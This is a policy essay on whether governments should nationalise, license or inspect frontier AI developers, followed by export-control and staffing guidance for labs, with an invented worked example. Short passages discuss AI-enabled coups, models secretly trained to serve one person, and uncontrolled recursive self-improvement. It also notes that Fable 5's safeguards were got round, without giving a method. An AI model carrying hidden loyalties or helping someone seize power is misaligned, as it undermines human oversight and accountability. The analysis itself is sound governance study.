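| Strong form | Congress funds a joint project in which officials decide when training starts and stops | A private company builds a system that speeds up research tenfold, and officials neither direct the training nor acquire the model |
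| Strong form | The government takes a controlling stake in a leading developer | A rival steals frontier weights, and the government responds only with security rules |
| Weak form | Officials block a release that a developer considers safe, and the block lasts | A developer refuses the pre-release review, launches a covered model and suffers no penalty |
| Weak form | The Pentagon forces its only suitable supplier to drop its limits on use | The Pentagon's only suitable supplier keeps those limits |
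| Weak form | A court upholds a worldwide licence requirement for the use of a model | A court strikes one down, and the government finds no other way to restrict the model |

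## Would state control make dangerous AI safer?

Supporters of a government takeover of frontier AI argue that private companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies, and that nobody elected the people who run those companies. These arguments are hard to settle because the same measure can reduce one danger and increase another. For example, a sealed government site would make a model harder to steal, but it would keep out most of the people who might notice officials misusing it.

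### Protection against theft and sabotage

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) presents the most detailed security case. Harris and Harris, of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers and researchers at leading AI companies. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer.

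A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key part of a $2 billion data centre, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the weights of the company's most valuable model. He said the company left the flaws unfixed for months. Researchers also said that a ten-minute conversation could convey ideas that make training ten times more efficient, so guarding the weights is not enough.

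Outsiders cannot check much of this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the authors blacked out many technical details. Public cases support it, including that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. But Harris and Harris advise the government to assume that China already knows every training method the American companies know. If it does, it is surprising that Chinese models still trail American ones, although a shortage of chips could explain the gap.

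Private companies have a weak incentive to spend enough on security. Strict vetting and isolated networks slow research, and a company that adopts them when its competitors don't may fall behind. A government project would not face that commercial pressure.

Governments have failed to keep secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. In 2016 and 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), and attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. Hackers linked to China stole the background-check records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office. These cases are good reasons to doubt that a government site would keep China out, but they do not prove that companies would have done better, because governments attract the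 most capable spies.

Harris and Harris acknowledge that strict security would make it harder to recruit researchers. A senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, and strict vetting would exclude some of them. Others might refuse to move to a remote site or hand over their phones for inspection. Harris and Harris also consider the government's ordinary clearance process too slow and too poorly informed, and want private firms to do the background checks.

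Most of the energy, defence and security specialists consulted for the paper, including some officials, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The paper therefore recommends a partnership in which officials supervise security while the AI companies do much of the research. Many of its proposals do not require even a partnership. For example, the NSA could test companies' defences and warn them about threats, and the government could pay for more secure hardware. The evidence supports much more government help with security, but it does not establish that the government has to own or run the laboratories.

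### One project or several

Competition can lead companies to cut safety work, and merging them into one project would end the race between them. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that the safety gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and because regulation could slow several companies at once.

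Rival companies also check each other. They can examine competitors' models and publish safety research to look more responsible. Some evidence for this came in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to find a single project's mistakes.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States might increase its lead by pooling its computing power, then use the extra time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop.

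Harris and Harris expect that China would respond to an American project by speeding up its own and trying to disrupt the American one. But they think the two countries are arguably on that path already, and they doubt that the Chinese government could push much harder than it does. That doubt seems misplaced, because most Chinese developers are still private companies and Beijing could centralise a great deal more. The Manhattan Project is one precedent, since Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima. But he was reacting to a weapon that had already destroyed a city, so his response is weak evidence of how China would react to a merger of laboratories.

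A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but a successful thief would gain more. Forethought therefore expects centralisation to help more against weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than against China, which has the skill to steal from it and would have an even stronger motive. Forethought guesses that, overall, a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and its note relies on reasoning about incentives, without measurements of how laboratories or governments behave.

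An international project might avoid a race between national ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, although Forethought does not plan to continue the work. In 2025, Harris and Harris reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so this consensus has weakened at least slightly.

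### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that fear of sabotage could restrain a race to build superintelligence. On this view, a state close to building it threatens its rivals because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project first, perhaps by hacking it or attacking its data centres. Because every state can foresee this, none should make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

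On this view, a national project to win the race could make the United States less safe, because openly trying to win invites sabotage. The project would also be hard to hide. Specialists told Harris and Harris that its electricity use would reveal it, and that spreading it across distant sites would leave the links between them exposed.

Harris and Harris agree that sabotage is likely but conclude that the United States should disrupt Chinese projects from the start while protecting its own. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke China as well.

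The two strategies conflict over how well to protect a data centre. Deterrence by sabotage works only while a rival believes it can still stop the project. If the United States made its data centre nearly invulnerable, China might attack before the defences were complete.

The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because governments could observe nuclear tests and count missile silos, but they cannot easily tell how close a training run is to superintelligence. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. The $20,000 attack described to Harris and Harris is some evidence that sabotage is feasible, but there is no comparable evidence that fear of sabotage has made any government slow down.

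### Public ownership for public benefit

Other supporters of state ownership care less about China than about who profits from AI and who directs it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Nathan Sanders and the security researcher Bruce Schneier propose turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them.

Their plan would split each company in two. National laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, and publicly owned utilities would run the data centres, much as some cities run water or electricity services. They expect this to produce models that serve the public instead of advertisers, and to reduce wasteful training runs by competing companies. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. This is evidence that a state can run an AI laboratory, but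 not that it can stay at the frontier.

Money would be a serious obstacle. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research portfolio at $200 billion, while Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. Public laboratories would probably train fewer and smaller models, which Schneier and Sanders would welcome. They also want to bring the highest salaries into line with civil service pay, which might lead many of the best researchers to leave for any remaining private companies.

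The plan also conflicts with the security case for state control. Schneier and Sanders want open, transparent models, while Harris and Harris want secret research on isolated networks. A government could publish some models and guard others, but it could not give the public full access to the most dangerous ones and still keep them from China.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without paying and without waiting for them to fail. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men. The act no longer allows the government to requisition property, and the Constitution requires compensation. His question about who gave these men so much power does not depend on the legal argument, but he would need another way to take it from them.

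### Unchecked power in a few hands

Public ownership makes AI more accountable only if somebody can hold the officials in charge to account. R Street Institute argues that politicians would use their control for political ends, and there is some evidence for this from other industries. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran. A more relevant example is Judge Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for public criticism, although the D.C. Circuit saw the motive differently.

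The gravest danger is that someone uses AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but sufficiently capable AI might do much of their work. Forethought thinks developing AI in a single project would increase the risk, because no competitor would have a comparable system and the project would be closely tied to the government. Fewer independent experts would also be able to discover whether someone had secretly trained the AI to serve one person or group.

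No one has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on expected capabilities and the general history of concentrated power. The argument also applies to companies. Harris and Harris found that lab insiders worried about the heads of their own companies, and they warn that automated research could leave one or two people in control of a company's most advanced work. But several companies can restrain each other, and a government can restrain them all. A merged project would lose the first check and weaken the second.

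Harris and Harris support a national project, but they suggest that a temporary political appointee could end up with more power than any leader in history. They recommend rules modelled partly on the control of nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions, nobody could use a highly persuasive model alone, and overseers would talk directly to the researchers. The nuclear comparison has limits, because a nuclear officer chooses between a few actions, while someone with a superintelligent system could ask it for almost anything.

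Such safeguards have to exist before the project becomes powerful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends seven features to reduce the risks of a government project. Forethought accepts that good design would help, and suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But it doubts that this arrangement would last, because a project with no competitors could drop it once the project was powerful enough to ignore its critics.

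### Licensing and inspection without ownership

A government could inspect AI developers and control their releases without owning the companies, which could still act as checks on each other. In June 2026, two leading companies proposed federal laws along these lines. The table compares OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
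|---|---|---|
| Who tests a model | The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, before release | The developer, with at least one independent evaluator reviewing its work |
| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | The government, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models, with no fixed threshold | Large companies whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train |
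| State laws on the same risks | Federal law would replace them | Federal law would replace them only if it were at least as strong as Anthropic's plan |

OpenAI's plan would make testing compulsory but leave the final decision with the developer. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. The deadline would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by never finishing the test, but Congress would have to give CAISI enough people to make the test meaningful.

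Khan also points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If Congress cancelled state laws before such methods existed, it would replace working rules with unfinished ones. Nationalisation would not solve the measurement problem, because a government laboratory would need the same tests to know whether its own models were safe.

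Anthropic's plan would give officials a veto, with fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue, and proposes safeguards against abuse of that power. Anthropic published the plan on 10 June. Two days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models under export law, without the kind of procedure the company had asked for.

The plan would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This exempts small companies, but it could miss an efficient developer with a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would fall below the computing power threshold whatever its developer's size.

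Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. That would give officials control over research, which neither the export order nor the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic did.

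The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary wait of 14 days per generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. The voluntary wait would then add 84 days in total, and the proposed legal wait roughly 12 to 18 months. The longer delay could help if safety researchers used it well, but nobody knows how many generations there would be or how much time the researchers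 need.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that large companies can afford to follow and new competitors cannot. In September, Sacks had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. He also opposes nationalisation, because he thinks it would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

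The charge has some historical support. R Street Institute cites Alfred Kahn, an economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. He concluded that the board protected the airlines so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. But a regulator that only tested AI models for specific dangers would have fewer favours to give than one that controlled routes and fares.

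Anthropic's thresholds exempt small companies, which also counts against the simplest version of the charge. But a company about to cross them would still face a barrier, and Khan raises the same worry about OpenAI's undefined threshold. A few established companies could afford audits much more easily than a new rival reaching the frontier.

Amodei may also sincerely believe in the danger. Harris and Harris asked 12 current or former frontier researchers how likely humans were to lose control of superintelligent AI, and found no noticeable difference between the answers of those with a financial interest in an AI company and those without. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, and even a sincere executive can propose rules that suit the company. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's plan, so investors did not seem to expect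 the voluntary limits to cost the company much.

Some critics want strict regulation but do not trust the companies to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ackerman attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block models above a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, calling it permission to harm up to 50 people. This criticism is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms lawful, but a company that would have to obey the threshold should not choose it.

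Leaving safety to developers, as Sacks prefers, also creates a conflict of interest, because each company judges its own product. Khan suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. This might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private auditors. The government would need its own experts and guaranteed access to the models, but it would not have to take over the companies.

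## What does this mean for a private developer of frontier models?

Developers have to hire people, sign contracts and release models under the existing rules while companies and officials argue over new ones. Some of their duties are clear, but others rest on legal theories that no court has tested, and each developer has to decide how much to spend preparing for the possibility that a court accepts them.

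### Settled duties and guesses

| Question for the developer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does it need a licence before foreign staff see controlled weapons drawings? | Settled: yes |
| Must it obey an is-informed letter while disputing it? | Yes in practice, unless a court suspends the letter |
| Must it show the government a new model before release? | No legal duty, but refusing could be costly |
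| Does ITAR cover its general-purpose model? | Probably not |
| Is it the exporter if its chatbot gives technical data to a foreigner? | Probably, but there is no official guidance |
| Is ordinary remote use by a foreigner an export? | A guess: older official opinions suggest not, but the June order assumed so |

Mayer Brown describes two readings of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. On the broad reading, a developer could need licences for foreign customers and for foreign engineers who maintain its systems. On the narrow reading, the Commerce Department was concerned only with the models' ability to produce cyberattacks.

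It is also unclear what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. Tech Policy Press distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive ability. A developer can answer the first concern by showing that rival models can do the same things, but that evidence does not address the second. Developers therefore have reason to keep two sets of records, one comparing the model with its competitors and one showing how well its safeguards work.

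The government's framework for reviewing new models might settle some of this, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised it in early August without publishing it. The paper adds that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, so a developer that wants British officials to test its next model should ask the US government first.

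### Foreign staff

There is no public figure for how many employees of American AI developers are foreign persons in the legal sense. *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, identified 217 leading AI researchers who worked in the United States between 2010 and 2021, and found that 70% were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China. But about three-quarters of the 217 worked mainly at universities, and the study does not report their immigration status. Many are probably US persons, because citizens and permanent residents are US persons wherever they were born.

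The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives a much lower figure. Its *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on the H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3% of the American AI workforce. This estimate covers only one type of visa and includes many companies that do no frontier research. The share of foreign persons at a frontier developer is probably between the two figures. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading developers at up to 70%, but gives no source.

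Developers want these employees. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier AI companies sharply increased their applications for foreign workers despite a fee of $100,000 each, which a judge struck down in June.

Earlier in 2026, officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, according to a news report cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. Such a ban would affect recent arrivals most, because they have had the least time to become permanent residents.

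Even a small loss of researchers could matter. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with American ones.

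Just Security recommends vetting people according to what they can access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for biological or cyber risks would also answer questions about their travel and foreign contacts. The few who can copy the weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance.

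California law makes vetting harder for a developer, because an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the inquiry and let that person request a copy of the report, which could reveal what investigators suspect. Federal agencies could withhold that information and give the developer only a recommendation. A June memorandum directs them to offer help with vetting.

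Vetting does not replace a licence where the law requires one. Each application under the EAR covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Latham & Watkins explains that a person's nationality under the EAR is their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, whereas under ITAR it includes every citizenship they have held. An engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR.

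American policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, so Just Security suggests keeping them out of tests that try to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work. This is much less damaging than a general ban, though it excludes people from some of the most important safety tests.

### Customers and sudden shutdowns

To obey an order like the June one without cutting off Americans, a developer has to know its users' nationalities. Anthropic was already planning closer identity checks before the order, although HSF Kramer assumed that its new privacy policy, which covers nationality, was a response to it. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order.

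The changes described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) apply only to consumer accounts. Businesses often build a model into their own software, so the developer may see a company's account but not the employee behind a request. The developer would have to rely on those businesses to check whether their staff are US persons. Passports alone would not be enough, because a Brazilian with permanent residence in the United States is a US person.

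Customers need their own plans for losing access to a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to trace every tool that calls a frontier model, including software that switches to the newest version automatically. It also recommends that they check whether a substitute meets their promises to clients and their rules on data, and record when they stopped using the restricted model. Latham & Watkins suggests that new contracts include protection against remote-access restrictions.

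The developer can help by keeping an older model running and testing the switch to it in advance. It has good reason to, because customers who leave may not come back. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order gave OpenAI an advantage, since its GPT-5.5 had broadly similar cyber abilities and stayed on the market.

### Keeping a defence version separate

A developer that sells to both weapons makers and the public should treat its defence and public models as separate products from the moment it copies the weights. Improvements to the base model can go into the defence version, but very little should go the other way. This arrangement follows from the rule that controlled information stays controlled when someone copies it into a new system, although ITAR does not prescribe the arrangement itself.

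The developer should keep the following out of the base model and off its ordinary network:

- the customer's drawings, test results and training examples
- the defence version's weights, and its answers if anyone might train another model on them
- logs and fault reports that describe the weapon.

A developer can easily overlook that its logs of engineers' exchanges with the defence version may contain technical data. The logs are kept as a precaution against illegal exports, but storing them in the wrong place could itself cause an illegal export.

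General lessons from defence work are less of a problem. If engineers working on the defence version find a faster way to train any model, they can probably use it elsewhere, provided it reveals nothing about the weapon. A US person should first check that it doesn't and keep a record of the reasoning.

Alternatively, the weapons maker could train its own copy of the model on its own network, so that the developer never holds the drawings. Fewer of the developer's staff would then need access to controlled information. But the developer would have to hand over its weights and trust the weapons maker to protect them.

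### An invented lab with 2,000 staff

All the figures in this example are invented. A lab employs 1,400 US persons and 600 foreign persons in the United States, and 120 of the foreign persons hold or once held Chinese citizenship. The lab is about to launch a general-purpose model worldwide and expects 10 million users, 7 million of them abroad, and $4 billion a year in revenue. An American missile manufacturer offers the lab $60 million a year for a version trained on the manufacturer's controlled drawings.

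| Material | US persons (1,400) | Other foreign persons (480) | Current or former Chinese citizens (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its weights | Yes | Yes, unless an order forbids it | Yes, unless an order forbids it |
| Weapons-related tests of the base model | Yes | After vetting, and sometimes only with a licence | Safest to exclude them |
| Missile drawings and the defence version | Yes, if assigned to the project | Only with a State Department licence | Almost certainly not |

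The lab has to register with the State Department before it starts the defence work. It can staff the project with 40 US persons without a licence for any of them. If it wants to add five foreign specialists, each needs permission, and one who was once a Chinese citizen would almost certainly not get it.

Delivering the finished model to the manufacturer's American staff requires no licence. If an allied navy buys the missile and wants the model too, someone must get permission to export it, and the lab needs approval before its engineers train the navy's staff. Releasing the base model worldwide probably requires no licence.

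Suppose the Commerce Department bars all foreigners from the base model a week after the launch. The lab's 600 foreign employees lose access immediately. If 45 of the 100 people who maintain the safeguards are among them, the other 55 have to fix whatever worried the government. The lab cannot tell which of its users are foreign, so it also cuts off 3 million Americans. The missile manufacturer can probably keep using its version, because that version runs on the manufacturer's own computers and falls under the State Department's rules.

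If the order lasts 18 days, as Anthropic's did, the lab loses about $197 million in revenue, more than the defence contract would bring in over three years. If customers move half their spending to the lab's older model, the loss falls to about $99 million.

Identity checks would help less than a tested fallback model, which is the better investment on these numbers. If the lab had already verified 2 million of its American users and all users spent the same amount, it could save about $39 million of the $197 million. That might not justify the checks if they discouraged many people from signing up and such orders were rare.

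### Why avoiding defence work is not enough

A developer that refuses military customers would avoid most of the work that ITAR requires and any argument about autonomous weapons. It would still be subject to export control, because the June order concerned what two commercial models could do and who could use them. A civilian chatbot can also give a foreign user technical data.

The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted its models. Stan reports that in October, Emil Michael of the Pentagon told The Information that the company's return was not up for discussion. In the same interview, he threatened export controls, a threat that applies equally to companies with no military contracts.

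### Four strategies and their costs

The last column is for the invented lab, assuming it also earns $400 million a year from companies that work for the Pentagon and would lose a quarter of that revenue if the government declared it a supply-chain risk.

| Strategy | Advantage | Main cost | Effect on the lab's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all lawful military uses | Keeps defence customers | Gives up control over how the military uses the model | Gains $60 million |
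| Set limits and risk exclusion | Keeps some control over use | May lose contractors as well as the Pentagon | Forgoes $60 million and loses $100 million if excluded |
| Avoid defence work | Avoids most ITAR work | Gives up the income and some contact with officials | Forgoes $60 million |
| Seek a clear statute | Could make export rules predictable | Takes years and might produce stricter rules | No direct effect |

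Accepting all lawful uses is the most profitable choice on these numbers, but $60 million is only 1.5% of the lab's expected revenue from the base model. The lab could lose more than that if researchers resigned in protest. Selling only to civilian agencies might not let it keep its limits either. According to HSF Kramer, by mid-2026 the government had proposed contract terms that would give it free rein over all the AI tools it buys.

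This lab can afford to set limits, as Anthropic could, because most of its customers are civilian. A developer that sets limits should settle them before signing a contract, since a customer that has already built a model into its operations will object more strongly to new conditions.

A developer can seek a statute while pursuing the other three strategies, and it is the only one of the four that could make export orders more predictable. Seeking one can also irritate officials. Stan reports that Michael questioned companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals do not get there first.

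A clear law could still be strict. The proposed ENFORCE Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for exporting AI systems that may threaten national security. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that such bills may not distinguish dangerous systems from AI built into ordinary commercial products. A developer can currently argue in court that the department has no power over remote access, but a new statute could remove that argument. Developers would probably still be better off with a clear law, because a legal argument is little use to a company that has 90 minutes to comply.

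### Smaller and open-weight developers

Small developers face many of the same rules with fewer people. A start-up with 20 employees, six of them foreign persons, cannot easily run separate military and civilian teams. It may do better to choose one market, or to let a larger contractor handle the controlled data. Being small does not protect it from an export order either. Mayer Brown warns that the Commerce Department's reasoning could extend to any company that sells AI over the internet, especially one whose tools find software flaws. A start-up that builds on another company's model can also lose its product because of an order against its supplier, so it should keep a second supplier ready.

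Unlike closed developers, those that publish their weights can promise customers that no order will switch off a copy they already have. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. They call the timing deliberate, which may be true of the announcement, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order.

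Publishing a model's weights is also the riskiest decision for an American developer, because it is irreversible. The developer could offer remote access first, look for dangerous uses, and publish the weights some months later, but customers might choose a rival's open model in the meantime.

### Why moving abroad may not help

A commentator quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) warned that a sweeping order "risks pushing innovation offshore while China advances." Such an order would give developers a reason to move abroad, but an established American developer would find it hard to escape the export rules that way. Sending its weights to a new office in Toronto would be an export, and Latham & Watkins notes that items of American origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are.

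Training a new model abroad might not avoid American export controls either. The EAR also cover some foreign products that contain enough American material or come directly from American technology. Cremean (2026) describes the foreign direct product rule, along with controls on particular users and uses, as a way for American export law to reach overseas. It is unclear whether a model trained in Canada on American chips would count as such a product.

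The developer would still need those chips, and it might lose the exemption for American companies in the November 2026 chip rule if it moved its headquarters. Its American employees would still need permission to help a foreign army with a listed weapon. The ENFORCE Act could further restrict what they do abroad.

Moving abroad makes more sense for a new company than for an existing one. A start-up in London that trains its own model can hire Chinese researchers without an American deemed export licence, as long as it uses no controlled American technology. It would still depend on chips whose export the US government controls, and Britain could introduce its own restrictions.
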